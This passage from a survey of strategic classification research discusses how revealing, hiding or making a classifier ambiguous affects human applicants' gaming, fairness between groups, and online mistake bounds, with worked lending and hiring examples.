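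Grossman assumes that buyers can check the seller's statement afterwards, for instance by counting the apples. Applicants can check only part of what a lender says. If a lender publishes a range of 0.8 to 1.5 for its threshold, an applicant who reaches 1.5 and is turned down knows that the range was false. But if the real threshold is 0.6, everyone who reaches the range is approved, and applicants who stay below 0.6 can't tell that the range was wrong.

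## Groups that learn different amounts about the rule

Cohen and colleagues assume that all users start with the same beliefs and hear the same announcement. But applicants who hear nothing from a lender learn what they can from people they know, which put poorly connected borrowers at a disadvantage in Ghalme and colleagues' simulation. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when whole groups learn from separate circles of acquaintances.

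### Learning from one's own group

In this model the designer gives each user a score instead of accepting or rejecting her. The score is a weighted sum of her features, and she wants it to be as high as possible. Her true quality is also a weighted sum of her features, with weights w*, so changing her features changes her quality and gaming is impossible.

1. The designer chooses weights w, whose squares can add up to at most 1, and keeps them secret. It wants the largest total improvement in true quality across two groups.
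2. The first members of each group submit their features unchanged and receive scores.
3. Later members see the features and scores of earlier members of their own group and estimate the weights by least squares. If several sets of weights fit equally well, they choose the smallest.
4. They change their features to maximise their estimated score minus the cost of the change.

The scores contain no random error, so a group estimates the weights exactly wherever its data are informative. If nobody in a group has any savings, its members can't learn how the designer weights savings, and they assume a weight of zero. If two features are always equal within a group, its members can learn only the sum of their weights. When the real weights are 0.8 and 0, they estimate 0.4 for each and waste effort on the second feature.

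Group g estimates the weights w as Π_g w, the projection of w onto the space spanned by its members' features. Once the group has enough examples to cover that space, it can learn more only from people whose features lie outside the space.

Changing her features by Δ costs a user ½ΔᵀA_gΔ, where the matrix A_g describes her group's costs. Her best response is Δ = A_g⁻¹Π_g w. In the simplest case, where the cost is half the sum of the squared changes, she shifts each feature by the weight she thinks it has.

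### Equal and unequal improvement

Bechavod and colleagues give an example with these simple costs and three features, whose true weights are ⅔, ⅔ and ⅓. Group 1 can learn only about features 1 and 3, and group 2 only about features 2 and 3. If the designer uses the true weights, the two groups' improvements add up to 1.11. If the designer gives each feature a weight of 0.58, they add up to 1.15. Feature 3 matters least, but it gets extra weight because both groups know about it.

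Each group then improves by 0.58, although they know different things. With simple costs, the difference between the groups' improvements is

(‖Π₁w*‖² − ‖Π₂w*‖²) / ‖Π₁w* + Π₂w*‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The groups therefore improve equally if the parts of the true rule that they can learn about are equally important. If one group knows only about a feature with a true weight of 0.1 and the other only about one with a weight of 0.995, they improve by 0.01 and 0.99.

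The two groups improve equally for all possible true weights only if A₁⁻¹Π₁A₁⁻¹ equals A₂⁻¹Π₂A₂⁻¹. When their costs are the same, this means that both groups must be able to learn exactly the same things. Bechavod and colleagues also prove that with simple costs the difference in improvement is at most ‖Π₁w* − Π₂w*‖. This limit can be far too high, as in the three-feature example, where it is 0.94 but the difference is zero.

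### How a group can get worse

A designer who wants everyone to improve can still make one group worse. In another example from Bechavod and colleagues, quality depends only on feature 2. The easiest way for group 1 to raise feature 2 also lowers feature 1, but in group 2 the two features tend to rise and fall together. The rule with the largest total improvement gives feature 1 a negative weight. Members of group 2 know only about feature 1, so they lower it, and feature 2 falls too. If the true weight of feature 2 is 1, group 1's quality rises by 2.11 and group 2's falls by 0.16.

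Bechavod and colleagues state that no group gets worse if the groups' costs are equal or proportional, and conclude that unequal information alone can't make a group get worse. This holds if each group knows the exact weights of certain features and nothing about the others, but not in general. Suppose both groups have the simple costs, and the true weights are −0.1 and 1. Group 1 knows only about feature 1. In group 2 the features are always equal, so its members learn only the average of the two weights. The designer's best weights are about 0.61 and 0.79, because group 2 will raise feature 2 only if it also raises feature 1. Group 2 improves by 0.63, but group 1 raises the harmful feature and gets worse by 0.06.

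Using the true weights is safer because, with simple costs, each group then improves by ‖Π_g w*‖², which can't be negative. In the last example, this rule (scaled down to the permitted size) harms neither group, though total improvement falls from 0.57 to 0.41. If users can see the whole rule, the true weights make no group worse, whatever its costs.

### Simulations with credit and income data

Bechavod and colleagues tested the model on Taiwanese credit data with 24 features and on the Adult income data with 14. They split people into groups whose members might learn from each other, gave both groups the simple costs, and calculated their responses.

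| Data | Groups | Difference in improvement | Upper limit from the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit | Up to 25 years old / older | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Taiwan credit | College or graduate school / high school | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Taiwan credit | Married / not married | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Adult income | Up to 35 years old / older | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Adult income | Western countries / others | 0.66 | 0.89 |
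| Adult income | At least high school / less | 0.20 | 0.77 |

Every group improved. When the researchers drew the groups' costs at random instead, one of the Taiwanese age groups got worse.

These differences depend heavily on the researchers' assumption that each group can learn about only the five main directions in its data. Without this limit, a group in their model whose members differed even slightly in every feature could work out the whole rule from exact scores. The researchers also had no data on who knew whom, and chose the groups using what they call "folklore ideas" about social circles.

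### A noisy signal and unequal costs

Groups with equally good information can also fare differently if one can act on it more easily. In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025) let the designer choose how precisely to reveal the classifier's weights. Each user sees every weight with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. Naive users take this signal at face value, while Bayesian users combine it with a prior.

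With one feature, the effect of precision is easy to derive. Suppose the feature has a weight of θ, and changing it by d costs ½ad². A user who thinks the weight is m changes the feature by m/a. This raises her score by θm/a and costs her m²/(2a), so her net benefit is

θm/a − m²/(2a) = [θ² − (m − θ)²] / (2a).

What she loses by being wrong is proportional to her squared error. It is also larger if a is small, because people with low costs do more on the basis of a mistaken belief. If group 1 has the lower cost, its average net benefit exceeds group 2's by

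½(1/a₁ − 1/a₂)(θ² − average squared error).

For naive users, the average squared error is σ². The low-cost group therefore benefits more when the signal is precise. The groups benefit equally when σ equals the size of θ, and when σ is larger, the low-cost group does worse. The average gain in score is θ²/a at any precision, because the errors in the signal cancel out.

Bayesian users are more cautious. If their prior has mean θ₀ and standard deviation γ, they give the signal a weight of β = γ²/(γ² + σ²) and the prior mean a weight of 1 − β. Their average squared error is

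(1 − β)²(θ − θ₀)² + β²σ².

The first part comes from a mistaken prior and the second from noise. If γ is less than √2 times the error in the prior mean, a more precise signal always shifts the gap in favour of the low-cost group. If γ is larger, users started with a fairly good guess but little confidence in it, so an imprecise signal misleads them more than no signal would. The low-cost group's advantage is then smallest at some intermediate precision.

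### An example with two features

Avasarala and colleagues plot a case in which the true weights are 1 and 0.5. Raising the first feature by one unit costs a member of group 1 one point and a member of group 2 two points. For the second feature, the costs are 0.5 points for group 1 and 1.5 for group 2. With several features and costs of this kind, the one-feature formula applies to each feature separately, and the results are summed. The table gives average net benefits, assuming that Bayesian users start with a prior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for each weight.

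| Error in signal (σ) | Naive: group 1 | Naive: group 2 | Gap | Bayesian: group 1 | Bayesian: group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full disclosure) | 0.375 | 0.167 | 0.208 | 0.375 | 0.167 | 0.208 |
| 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.253 | 0.119 | 0.134 |
| 1 | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.250 | 0.172 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 2 | −2.625 | −1.000 | −1.625 | 0.215 | 0.100 | 0.115 |
| No signal | – | – | – | 0.313 | 0.135 | 0.177 |

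For Bayesian users, making the signal more precise narrows the gap until σ is about 1.08 and widens it after that. For naive users, the gap closes at σ = 0.67.

Both kinds of equality are unattractive. Naive users in both groups then get a net benefit of only 0.03. For Bayesian users, the gap is smallest near the point where both groups do worst, and both groups do best under full disclosure. With a single feature, disclosure doesn't change the ratio between the groups' benefits, which is always a₂ to a₁.

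The case for intermediate precision also depends on holding the true weights fixed. Suppose the designer chooses σ before knowing the weights, and users' prior correctly describes how likely each set of weights is. The average squared error for each weight is then γ²σ²/(γ² + σ²), which always falls as the signal gets more precise. On average, greater precision therefore widens the gap in net benefit.

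### When one group starts out knowing more

Avasarala and colleagues then combine the two models. Each group's prior mean is correct for the part of the rule it knows and zero for the rest. If costs are equal, a more precise signal narrows the gap between groups, because each group learns about the part it was missing. The difference in average score gains is proportional to 1 − β, and the difference in net benefits is proportional to (1 − β)².

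If the groups' costs also differ, the effect of full disclosure depends on which group lacks which information. In the two-feature example, suppose the low-cost group knows both weights and the high-cost group knows only the first. Without a signal, the low-cost group's score rises by 0.50 more than the high-cost group's, and full disclosure reduces this difference to 0.42. If the high-cost group is better informed instead, full disclosure increases the difference from 0.17 to 0.42.

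### Accuracy and equality together

When users respond by improving, a designer that cares about both accuracy and equality has good reason to publish the true weights. The weights stay accurate after users respond, no group gets worse, and groups that find improvement equally hard improve by the same amount. If improvement is harder for some groups than for others, a gap remains. A vaguer signal reduces the gap in net benefit, but mainly by making people misdirect their effort.

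Gaming changes this, because the difference in score gains is then an error that gives equally qualified people from the two groups different scores. Bechavod and colleagues note that regulation often requires one rule for everyone. Avasarala and colleagues leave accuracy to future work, but their formulas give some indication of it. In the two-feature example, naive users' average score gains differ by 0.42 at any precision. Choosing σ = 0.67 to equalise net benefits would leave this difference in place and add random errors with a standard deviation of 0.48 to the low-cost group's scores, so full disclosure is more accurate.

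With the Bayesian users in the table, silence is more accurate. It reduces the difference in score gains to 0.29 and adds no random error. It also narrows the gap in net benefit slightly, from 0.208 to 0.177, but leaves both groups worse off. Silence reduces the difference in score gains because these users underestimate the first weight. If they had expected it to be 1.5, silence would increase the difference to 0.54.

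The designer could also lower the disadvantaged group's costs. Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025), in *To Give or Not to Give?*, simulated a system that can tell rejected applicants how to improve. Applicants may follow the advice or falsely copy a successful profile that has become public. As the system advised more people, more applicants copied and fewer improved, which gives the designer a reason to withhold advice. But withholding it often hurt disadvantaged groups most. Large subsidies for real improvement narrowed the gaps between groups, but small ones could widen the gap in how many people improved, because mainly people with low costs could use them.

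Chen and colleagues keep the classifier fixed. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) proves that if the designer can adjust the classifier, subsidies for manipulation can leave both groups worse off on average, because the designer responds with a stricter classifier.

### What the linear models leave out

In these models, group members with the same beliefs all change their features by the same amount, wherever they start, and a small mistake does little harm. But a real lender either accepts or rejects an applicant, and Ghalme and colleagues showed that users who guess a threshold slightly too low can waste all their effort. Small differences in information between groups could therefore matter much more than the linear formulas imply.

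Comparing group averages also hides differences between individuals. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) proves that a classifier can treat two groups equally and still treat similar people differently. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) prove that fixed thresholds violate fairness between similar individuals, and use linear programming to find randomised classifiers that satisfy it.

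Even the guarantee that an accurate rule harms no group can fail when quality isn't a linear function of features. *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a job for which people can be overqualified. Quality is 4x(1 − x), where x is skill, so it is highest at x = 0.5. The employer uses this formula as its score. Everyone starts at a skill level of 0.4, with a quality of 0.96, and changing skill by d takes d² in effort. Applicants know only that the score rises with skill at a rate of 0.8 at their current level. They assume that it keeps rising at that rate and move to a skill level of 0.8, where their quality is 0.64. If they knew the whole formula, they would stop at 0.48 and their quality would rise to 0.998.

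## Hiding the classifier when decisions repeat

In most of the models so far, the designer chooses a rule once. A real lender makes decisions every day and can change its rule between them, while applicants can look at past decisions and adjust. Knowing today's rule is less useful to applicants if the lender is about to replace it.

### Who moves first when both sides adapt

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) let both sides learn over time and showed that the slower side becomes the leader of the Stackelberg game, because the faster side has time to settle on its best response before the slower one moves again. A bank that keeps its rule for years is the leader, as in the basic game. An email provider that retrains its filter every few hours is the follower if spammers change their messages once a week. Those spammers learn little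 from today's filter, since they need to predict how the provider will react to their next messages.

Following can be better for the designer. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, the designer predicts an outcome as θ times a feature x. Before any gaming, x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the best θ is 1. Users want high predictions, and each can raise x by up to 2. If they all raise it by μ, the designer's squared error, apart from unavoidable noise, is

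(1 − θ)² + μ²θ².

If the designer leads, everyone raises x by 2, so the designer's best choice is θ = 0.2, with an error of 0.8. Users' predictions go up by 0.4. If users lead, they know that the designer will respond to an increase of μ in x by setting θ = 1/(1 + μ²), so they gain μ/(1 + μ²), which is largest at μ = 1. The designer then uses θ = 0.5, the error falls to 0.5, and users gain 0.5. Both sides do better because users raise x by less so that the designer will keep relying on it.

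But users have to hold back together. When θ is 0.5, a single user who raises x by 2 instead of 1 doubles her gain and has no visible effect on θ. If everyone does this, refitting brings θ back to 0.2. The example also doesn't let the designer subtract a constant from its predictions. Doing so would cancel a shift that is the same for everyone and leave no error in either order.

Zrnic and colleagues also prove that both sides do at least as well when users lead as when the designer leads in a logistic regression model where only unqualified users shift their features and the designer can't undo the gaming with a constant. This result also requires users to coordinate. In simulations, both sides gained from users leading when 10% or 50% of users were qualified and users could change their features a lot, but the order made no difference when 90% were qualified.

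### Users who learn from past rules

A designer might try to benefit from hiding its rule by changing it faster than users can learn it. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are unqualified, and each of them can fake one reference, from either an employer or a landlord. The rest are qualified, but half of them can get only a genuine employer's reference and the other half only a genuine landlord's reference.

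If the lender publishes its rule, it misclassifies at least half of its applicants. Accepting both kinds of reference approves everyone, accepting neither rejects all the qualified people, and accepting only one kind is worse than either. If the lender instead secretly alternates between the two kinds each year, and unqualified applicants fake whichever kind counted last year, they always fake the wrong one. The lender then errs only by rejecting qualified people who have the wrong kind, who make up 25% of applicants.

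This works only as long as applicants fail to notice the pattern. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) studies users who act on calibrated forecasts of the classifier's rule. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Users act before they see the current rule, and afterwards they see the rule or at least a decision based on it. For each action, their forecasts must be right on average over the rounds in which those forecasts led them to take it.

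Take the years in which unqualified applicants fake an employer's reference. If the lender accepts employers' references in a share a of those years and landlords' references in a share b, its average error is

½a + ¼(1 − a) + ¼(1 − b) = ½ + ¼(a − b).

Applicants fake an employer's reference only if they think it is at least as likely to count as a landlord's, and calibration means they are right about this on average. So a is at least as large as b, and the error in those years is at least one half. The same argument applies to the years in which they fake a landlord's reference, so the lender gains nothing by hiding its rule.

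Haghtalab and colleagues prove this in general. Against calibrated users, the designer's long-run average payoff can't exceed what it would get by publishing the best rule, or public lottery over rules, if it knew users' preferences. They also prove that the designer can get as close to this payoff as it likes without knowing those preferences. It tries out rules for many rounds each, watches how users respond, and then commits to a rule that would get the response it wants even if users' forecasts were slightly wrong.

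The guarantee is weak over any realistic period. The bound on the shortfall shrinks roughly like T^(−1/14), where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16,000 times as many rounds. The designer also has to know how quickly users' forecasts become accurate. If the forecasts are calibrated only over the whole history, users may be slow to notice a change after a long stable period, so the designer has to test each rule for longer.

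Calibration is also a strong assumption. Haghtalab and colleagues cite earlier work in which a designer facing users who learned by weaker methods did much better than publishing any classifier would have allowed.

### Counting mistakes on a manipulation graph

Long-run averages don't show how many people the designer misclassifies while still learning. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, count those mistakes and find that hiding the classifier can multiply their number.

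They describe gaming with a manipulation graph. Each point in the graph is a set of features, and an arrow from x to x′ means a user who starts at x can move to x′. For example, suppose credit scores come in steps of 0.25, a loan is worth 1, and raising a score costs the distance moved. Someone at 2 can profitably move to 2.25, 2.5 or 2.75, or stay where she is. The out-degree of a point is the number of places where a user who starts there could end up, in this case four. The in-degree is the number of places where a user who ends up there could have started, which is also four for a score of 2.75. The largest out-degree and in-degree in the graph are called k_out and k_in.

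Each round of the game has three steps.

1. The designer puts a rule into use.
2. A user arrives and moves to a point she can reach, or stays put.
3. The designer sees only where she ended up and accepts or rejects her. It then learns whether she was qualified.

A lender usually can't do the last part for people it rejects, because it never finds out whether they would have repaid.

The designer has a list of possible rules, one of which would classify everyone correctly if users knew it and responded to it. The mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes the designer's method can make on any sequence of users that fits this assumption. It depends partly on the Littlestone dimension d, which is the best possible mistake bound for a deterministic method if nobody games. With eight possible thresholds, d is 3, because the designer can predict so that each mistake rules out at least half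 of the remaining thresholds.

Shao and colleagues compare three cases. In the first, users see the rule and stay put unless moving would get them accepted. In the second, they also see the rule, but if they can't get accepted anywhere, they may move anyway. In the third, they know every past rule but not the current one. They give last round's rule a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. They then add up the weights of the past rules that accept each point they can reach, and go to the point with the highest total.

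| Case | Mistake bound for deterministic methods, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Revealed rule, users move only if it helps | d × k_out |
| Revealed rule, users may move when it doesn't help | d × k_in × k_out |
| Hidden rule, users average past rules | At most d × k_in × k_out / (1 − γ), or the number of possible rules if that is smaller |

The first two bounds are tight in the worst case. For hidden rules, Shao and colleagues prove that the factor 1/(1 − γ) is unavoidable on some graphs, up to the limit set by the number of rules, and that k_in is unavoidable when γ is close to 0. They leave open whether both factors can apply in full at once.

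### Why the designer can't tell where users started

Gaming makes learning harder even when the rule is public. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) gives the example of a star with a centre and ten outer points, where the right rule accepts exactly one outer point. If nobody gamed the rule, the designer could reject everyone until its first mistake, which would reveal the right point. But when people can game it, the first qualified user may start at the centre. If the designer rejects everyone, that user stays there, and the rejection reveals nothing about which point is right, because the user could have reached any of the ten. The designer has to accept outer points and rule them out as unqualified people get in, which can take nine mistakes.

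Ahmadi and colleagues also give a method that works on any graph. The designer accepts a point if at least a fraction 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules accept it, where Δ is the largest number of other points a user can reach. Every mistake then rules out at least that fraction of the remaining rules. With 1,000 possible rules and Δ = 10, the designer makes at most 83 mistakes, compared with about 10 if nobody games the classifier.

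The in-degree matters when users move for no benefit. Suppose users who start at A, B or C can each move to a shared point O or to one of four outer points of their own, which for B are B1 to B4. Users who start at O can move to A, B or C, and users who start at an outer point can't move. The right rule accepts only B2, so the qualified users are those who start at B or B2.

If users move only when moving helps them, the lender can begin by rejecting everyone. The first qualified user to arrive from B then stays at B, and the lender learns that the right point is one of B1 to B4. It then accepts all four and drops each point where an unqualified user turns up. The lender makes at most four mistakes in total.

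Now suppose the user from B moves to O, even though the lender rejects people there too. The lender learns only that someone from A, B or C was qualified, so all 12 outer points remain possible. It can narrow them down only by accepting people at outer points, and each wrong point lets in an unqualified user. This can take 11 mistakes.

Someone who knew the rule would have no reason to go to O. But if the rule is hidden and an earlier rule accepted O, she may think O is her best chance of being accepted.

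### Users who remember old rules

Users who average past rules also take time to notice a change. Suppose qualified people start at M and can move to L or R. The lender has long accepted people at L, but discovers that it should accept only those at R, because people who start at L are unqualified. If it publishes the new rule, the next user from M moves to R and is accepted.

If the lender hides the new rule, users from M keep going to L, and the lender wrongly rejects them. After n rounds, the new rule has a weight of 1 − γⁿ in their average and the old one has γⁿ. The new rule takes seven rounds to outweigh the old one with γ = 0.9, and 69 with γ = 0.99. The delay grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many rounds users remember. The lender can't avoid the problem by accepting L in the meantime, because that would let in the unqualified people who start there.

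The number of applicants in seven rounds depends on how long a round lasts. If the lender can change its rule after every applicant, seven rounds cover only seven people. Shao and colleagues also mention universities that publish their past cut-off scores. If a university sets its rule once a year, seven rounds include all the applicants from seven years.

Their solution is to update a hidden rule less often. The designer keeps each rule until it has made a fixed number of mistakes, and learns only from the last one. By then the rule has at least two thirds of the weight in users' estimates, so users respond to it almost as if they could see it. The designer waits for 12 mistakes before each update when γ = 0.9, and 111 when γ = 0.99.

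If the list of rules is short, the designer can instead accept any point that at least one remaining rule accepts. Each wrong acceptance eliminates at least one rule, and a wrong rejection can happen only right after a wrong acceptance. The designer therefore makes at most twice as many mistakes as there are rules, however long users' memories are.

### When hiding backfires

These bounds are compatible with Haghtalab and colleagues' result that hiding makes no difference in the long run. The number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit however many users arrive, so the error rate falls to zero whether or not the designer reveals the rule. Hiding the rule slows learning in the worst case but doesn't make the final rule less accurate.

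The assumption that some rule is perfect when published favours disclosure, because hiding can't improve on zero errors. For the same reason, the one-shot price of opacity can't be negative under that assumption. In the example with the two kinds of reference, no published rule was right more than half the time. The applicants who copied last year's rule behaved exactly like Shao and colleagues' users with γ close to 0, yet hiding the rule halved the lender's errors. Shao and colleagues' conclusion therefore doesn't carry over to settings where even the best published rule makes many mistakes.

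The in-degree factor also depends on moves being free, so that Shao and colleagues' users move for any increase in their estimated chances of acceptance. Suppose instead that moving costs a tenth of what acceptance is worth, so users move only if their estimated chances rise by more than a tenth. With γ = 0.9, once the lender has kept a rule for 22 rounds, older rules have less than a tenth of the weight, so nobody moves to a point that the current rule rejects. The lender then knows that rejected users are still where they started, and the in-degree no longer matters. The lender has to wait about twice as long before each update, but this is worthwhile when many starting points lead to the same place.

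If users experiment, however, the mistakes may never stop. Shao and colleagues show that users who follow some standard learning methods occasionally try a point other than the one with the best record, and that the designer wrongly rejects some of these users even after finding the perfect rule. They describe the number of mistakes as infinite, but the minimum they prove grows only like the square root of the number of rounds, so the error rate could still shrink to zero.

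The users in this model also know every past rule exactly, so a "hidden" rule is one published a round late. People who have to guess a rule from a few friends' results know much less, and might make more mistakes or different ones.

### Designers who choose rules at random

Shao and colleagues consider only deterministic designers, whose next rule an adversary can predict. A designer who instead draws each rule at random has to decide whether to reveal the draw before users respond.

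Ahmadi and colleagues found that revealing the draw is better in the worst case. If users know the probabilities but not the draw, and moving is free, an adversary can force the designer to make at least Δ/2 times as many mistakes as the best fixed rule. With Δ = 10, a designer whose best rule misclassifies 2% of users could end up misclassifying 10%. If the designer reveals the draw, its error rate approaches that of the best rule. But when a perfect rule exists, the lower bound for hidden draws is zero, so this result doesn't show that hiding is harmful in the case Shao and colleagues study.

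Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, improve the results for revealed draws. Their method doesn't require a perfect rule, and it makes about √(T ln n) more mistakes than the best rule, where T is the number of users and n is the number of possible rules. This is the best possible rate even without gaming. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 users, that is roughly 260 extra mistakes, ignoring constants. When a perfect rule exists, they show that randomising can reduce mistakes early on, but in the long run it can't beat the deterministic bound of d × k_out by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

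Their method relies on occasionally accepting everyone. In the simplest version, which assumes that a perfect rule exists, the designer accepts everyone in about 3% of rounds when there are 1,000 rules and 10,000 users, and otherwise picks one of the remaining rules at random. A user has no reason to change her features when everyone is accepted, so the designer sees her real ones and can remove every rule that would have misclassified her. If many of the remaining rules would misclassify a user, accepting everyone removes many of them. If few would, a randomly chosen rule is unlikely to make a mistake.

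This works because users know when the designer is accepting everyone. If the designer hid this, users would go wherever they thought their chances were best, and the designer couldn't be sure where they had started. Shao and colleagues leave open how well a designer can do with hidden rules if it randomises or if no rule is perfect.

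## Training a classifier together with what is disclosed about it

In Shao and colleagues' model, the designer either publishes each new rule or hides it completely. Hikri and Rosenfeld study a designer that trains a rule while choosing other rules to publish alongside it.

1. A regulator limits what the designer may publish, for instance by capping the number of rules in the set.
2. The designer uses labelled data to choose a rule h and an ambiguity set that contains it. It publishes the set but doesn't say which rule is real.
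3. Each user changes her features only if every rule in the set would then accept her, and only if this costs less than acceptance is worth.
4. The designer applies h.

In their example, a firm announces that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, but not both. Applicants who want to be sure of passing must prepare for both, which is easiest for those who are already good at both.

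### Planning for the worst rule

The users in step 3 are pessimists. The standard theory of such behaviour comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour they are betting on. No single prior explains this, because a low chance of red in the second urn means a high chance of black. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she had a set C of priors and chose the action with the highest value of

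min over P in C of E_P[utility].

One condition is that she likes hedging. If two bets are equally good to her, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

Hikri and Rosenfeld use the most extreme version, in which C contains every possible prior over the published rules. A prior that puts all its weight on the least favourable rule then gives the lowest expected utility, so probabilities no longer affect the user's decision. She either moves into the region that all the rules accept or stays where she is.

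Because the disclosed set must contain the real rule, everyone who changes their features gets accepted. In Cohen and colleagues' model, where users share a prior and maximize their expected payoff, people can spend effort reaching a threshold that turns out to be wrong. Their designer also starts with a fixed rule and has to know the prior. Hikri and Rosenfeld's designer can change the rule and doesn't need to know any probabilities, but must be right that users are pessimists.

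### An uncertain threshold

When the earlier lender discloses that its threshold lies between 0.8 and 1.5, pessimists respond as the applicants with a prior did. Those who start above 0.5 climb to 1.5 and are accepted. The lender would have accepted the same people if it had published its real threshold of 1 and applicants had been willing to climb at most half a point instead of a full point.

Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that ambiguity about a threshold always has the same effect as making manipulation harder. It reduces how far people will move, and the reduction equals the gap between the real threshold and the top of the disclosed range. The lender still accepts everyone whose score before gaming was above some level or, with many features, everyone who started on one side of a straight line. It therefore can't be more accurate than the best straight line would be if nobody gamed it, though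 it may get closer to that accuracy in practice.

Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Ambiguous Contracts*, found a similar limit for pay. An employer can gain by leaving a pessimistic worker unsure which of several pay schemes will apply, but not if, for any two of the schemes, one never pays less than the other. In that case, the worker considers only the least generous scheme, just as the applicants consider only the highest threshold.

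Pessimists and users with a prior can respond differently to the same announcement. In the earlier example with a list of thresholds, naming 1 and 1.9 gave the lender 100% accuracy because applicants thought the two equally likely. Pessimists would aim for 1.9, so only those who started above 0.9 would be approved, although everyone from 0.5 up was qualified, and accuracy would be 80%. The best announcement to pessimists has 1.3 as its highest threshold and gives 90% accuracy.

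### How two straight rules make a bent boundary

Ambiguity can have a larger effect when the rules use different features. Suppose the firm in the interview example hires everyone who scores at least 3 on its test, and the real test is on algorithms. The applicants fall into four groups of equal size. A job is worth 1 to an applicant, and changing scores takes effort equal to the straight-line distance moved. As in the basic game, preparing for the test doesn't change who is qualified.

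| Group | Algorithms | Problem-solving | Qualified? | If the firm announces the algorithms test | If it says the test will be one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | Yes | Hired | Hired |
| B | 2.2 | 3 | Yes | Climbs 0.8, hired | Climbs 0.8, hired |
| C | 2.8 | 1.5 | No | Climbs 0.2, hired | Stays, rejected |
| D | 0 | 0 | No | Stays, rejected | Stays, rejected |

If the firm announces the algorithms test, it wrongly hires group C and classifies 75% of applicants correctly. No other published linear rule does better. On a graph of the two scores, the line from A to B crosses the line from C to D, so no straight boundary can separate A and B from C and D, whether or not applicants game the rule.

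If the firm says only that the test will be one of the two, people in group C would need 3 on both to be sure of passing. The effort required would be 1.51, which is too much, so they give up. Group B needs only 0.8 more in algorithms, so its members raise their scores. Group A can't get to 3 in problem-solving, but its members pass the real test anyway. The firm classifies everyone correctly with a rule that is still a straight line, and the effective boundary bends because only some people choose to raise their scores.

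A designer who could announce anything could stop all movement by naming a rule and its opposite, because no features satisfy both. In this example, the designer would then get the same 75% as the best straight line. Hikri and Rosenfeld conclude that the designer usually wants the right amount of ambiguity rather than the maximum. They also require every rule in the set to agree weakly with the real one, so that moving towards any of them never lowers a user's real score.

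They extend the social burden to mean the average cost to qualified users of reaching the region that all the rules accept. With the real rule held fixed, adding rules to the set can raise this burden but never lower it. Because the burden is the cost of guaranteed acceptance, it can exceed what users need to be accepted by the real rule. In the example it is 1.9, the average of 3 for group A and 0.8 for group B, although group A gets hired at no cost.

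### Working out how users respond

To train a rule, the designer has to predict where each user will go. A pessimist moves to the nearest point that all the rules accept, called a projection, if it is close enough to be worth reaching. Standard software finds this point quickly when there are only a few rules and all are linear, because each rule adds one linear constraint.

The designer can also publish a range for each weight, for example that algorithms will count for between one and two times some reference amount. The set then contains infinitely many rules, though Hikri and Rosenfeld show that only the extreme ones matter, in which every weight is at the top or bottom of its range. But with d features there are 2ᵈ of these, or more than a billion with 30 features.

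For any one point, however, the least favourable rule is easy to identify. It gives each positive feature its lowest possible weight and each negative feature its highest. (Features can be negative if, for example, they measure the difference from an average.) The algorithm uses these rules to add constraints only as it needs them, an approach called the cutting-plane method.

1. Start with the user's own features as the candidate point, and an empty list of rules.
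2. Find the rule that is least favourable to the candidate. If even this rule accepts it, stop.
3. Otherwise add the rule to the list, find the point nearest to the user's original features that satisfies every rule on the list, and go back to step 2 with this point as the new candidate.

Suppose there are two features, each with a weight between 1 and 2, and a user needs a weighted total of at least 4. She starts at (3, −0.2). The least favourable weights are 1 and 2, which give her 2.6. The nearest point to her start that satisfies this rule is (3.28, 0.36). Her second feature is now positive, so the least favourable weights are 1 and 1, which give 3.64. The algorithm adds this rule, and the nearest point to her start that satisfies both rules is (3.6, 0.4). The least favourable weights there are still 1 and 1, which give exactly 4, so the algorithm stops after using two of the four extreme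 rules.

In the worst case, the algorithm has to go through all the extreme rules. In random tests with three to nine features, it took about 4 rounds on average and never more than 12. On the employment data described below, which have seven features, it averaged about 7 rounds and never took more than 32.

### A loss function for ambiguous rules

The designer trains the rule by adjusting the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the rule does on the data. For linear classifiers, a common choice is the hinge loss,

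max{0, 1 − ys},

where s is how far the person's total is above the threshold, and y is 1 if she is qualified and −1 if she isn't. This doesn't work if the designer plugs in the features that people have after responding. Everyone who moves stops at the boundary, so s is 0 for all of them. If the designer shifts the boundary a little, they shift with it and s is still 0, so the loss gives no hint about which way to adjust the weights.

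The usual solution, the strategic hinge loss, uses people's original features and adds a bonus r to the total for the distance they can move:

max{0, 1 − y(s + r)}.

When the rule is public, everyone gets the same bonus. Under ambiguity, people who are equally far from the real rule may be at different distances from the region that all the rules accept, so Hikri and Rosenfeld base each person's bonus on how far she is from the effective boundary.

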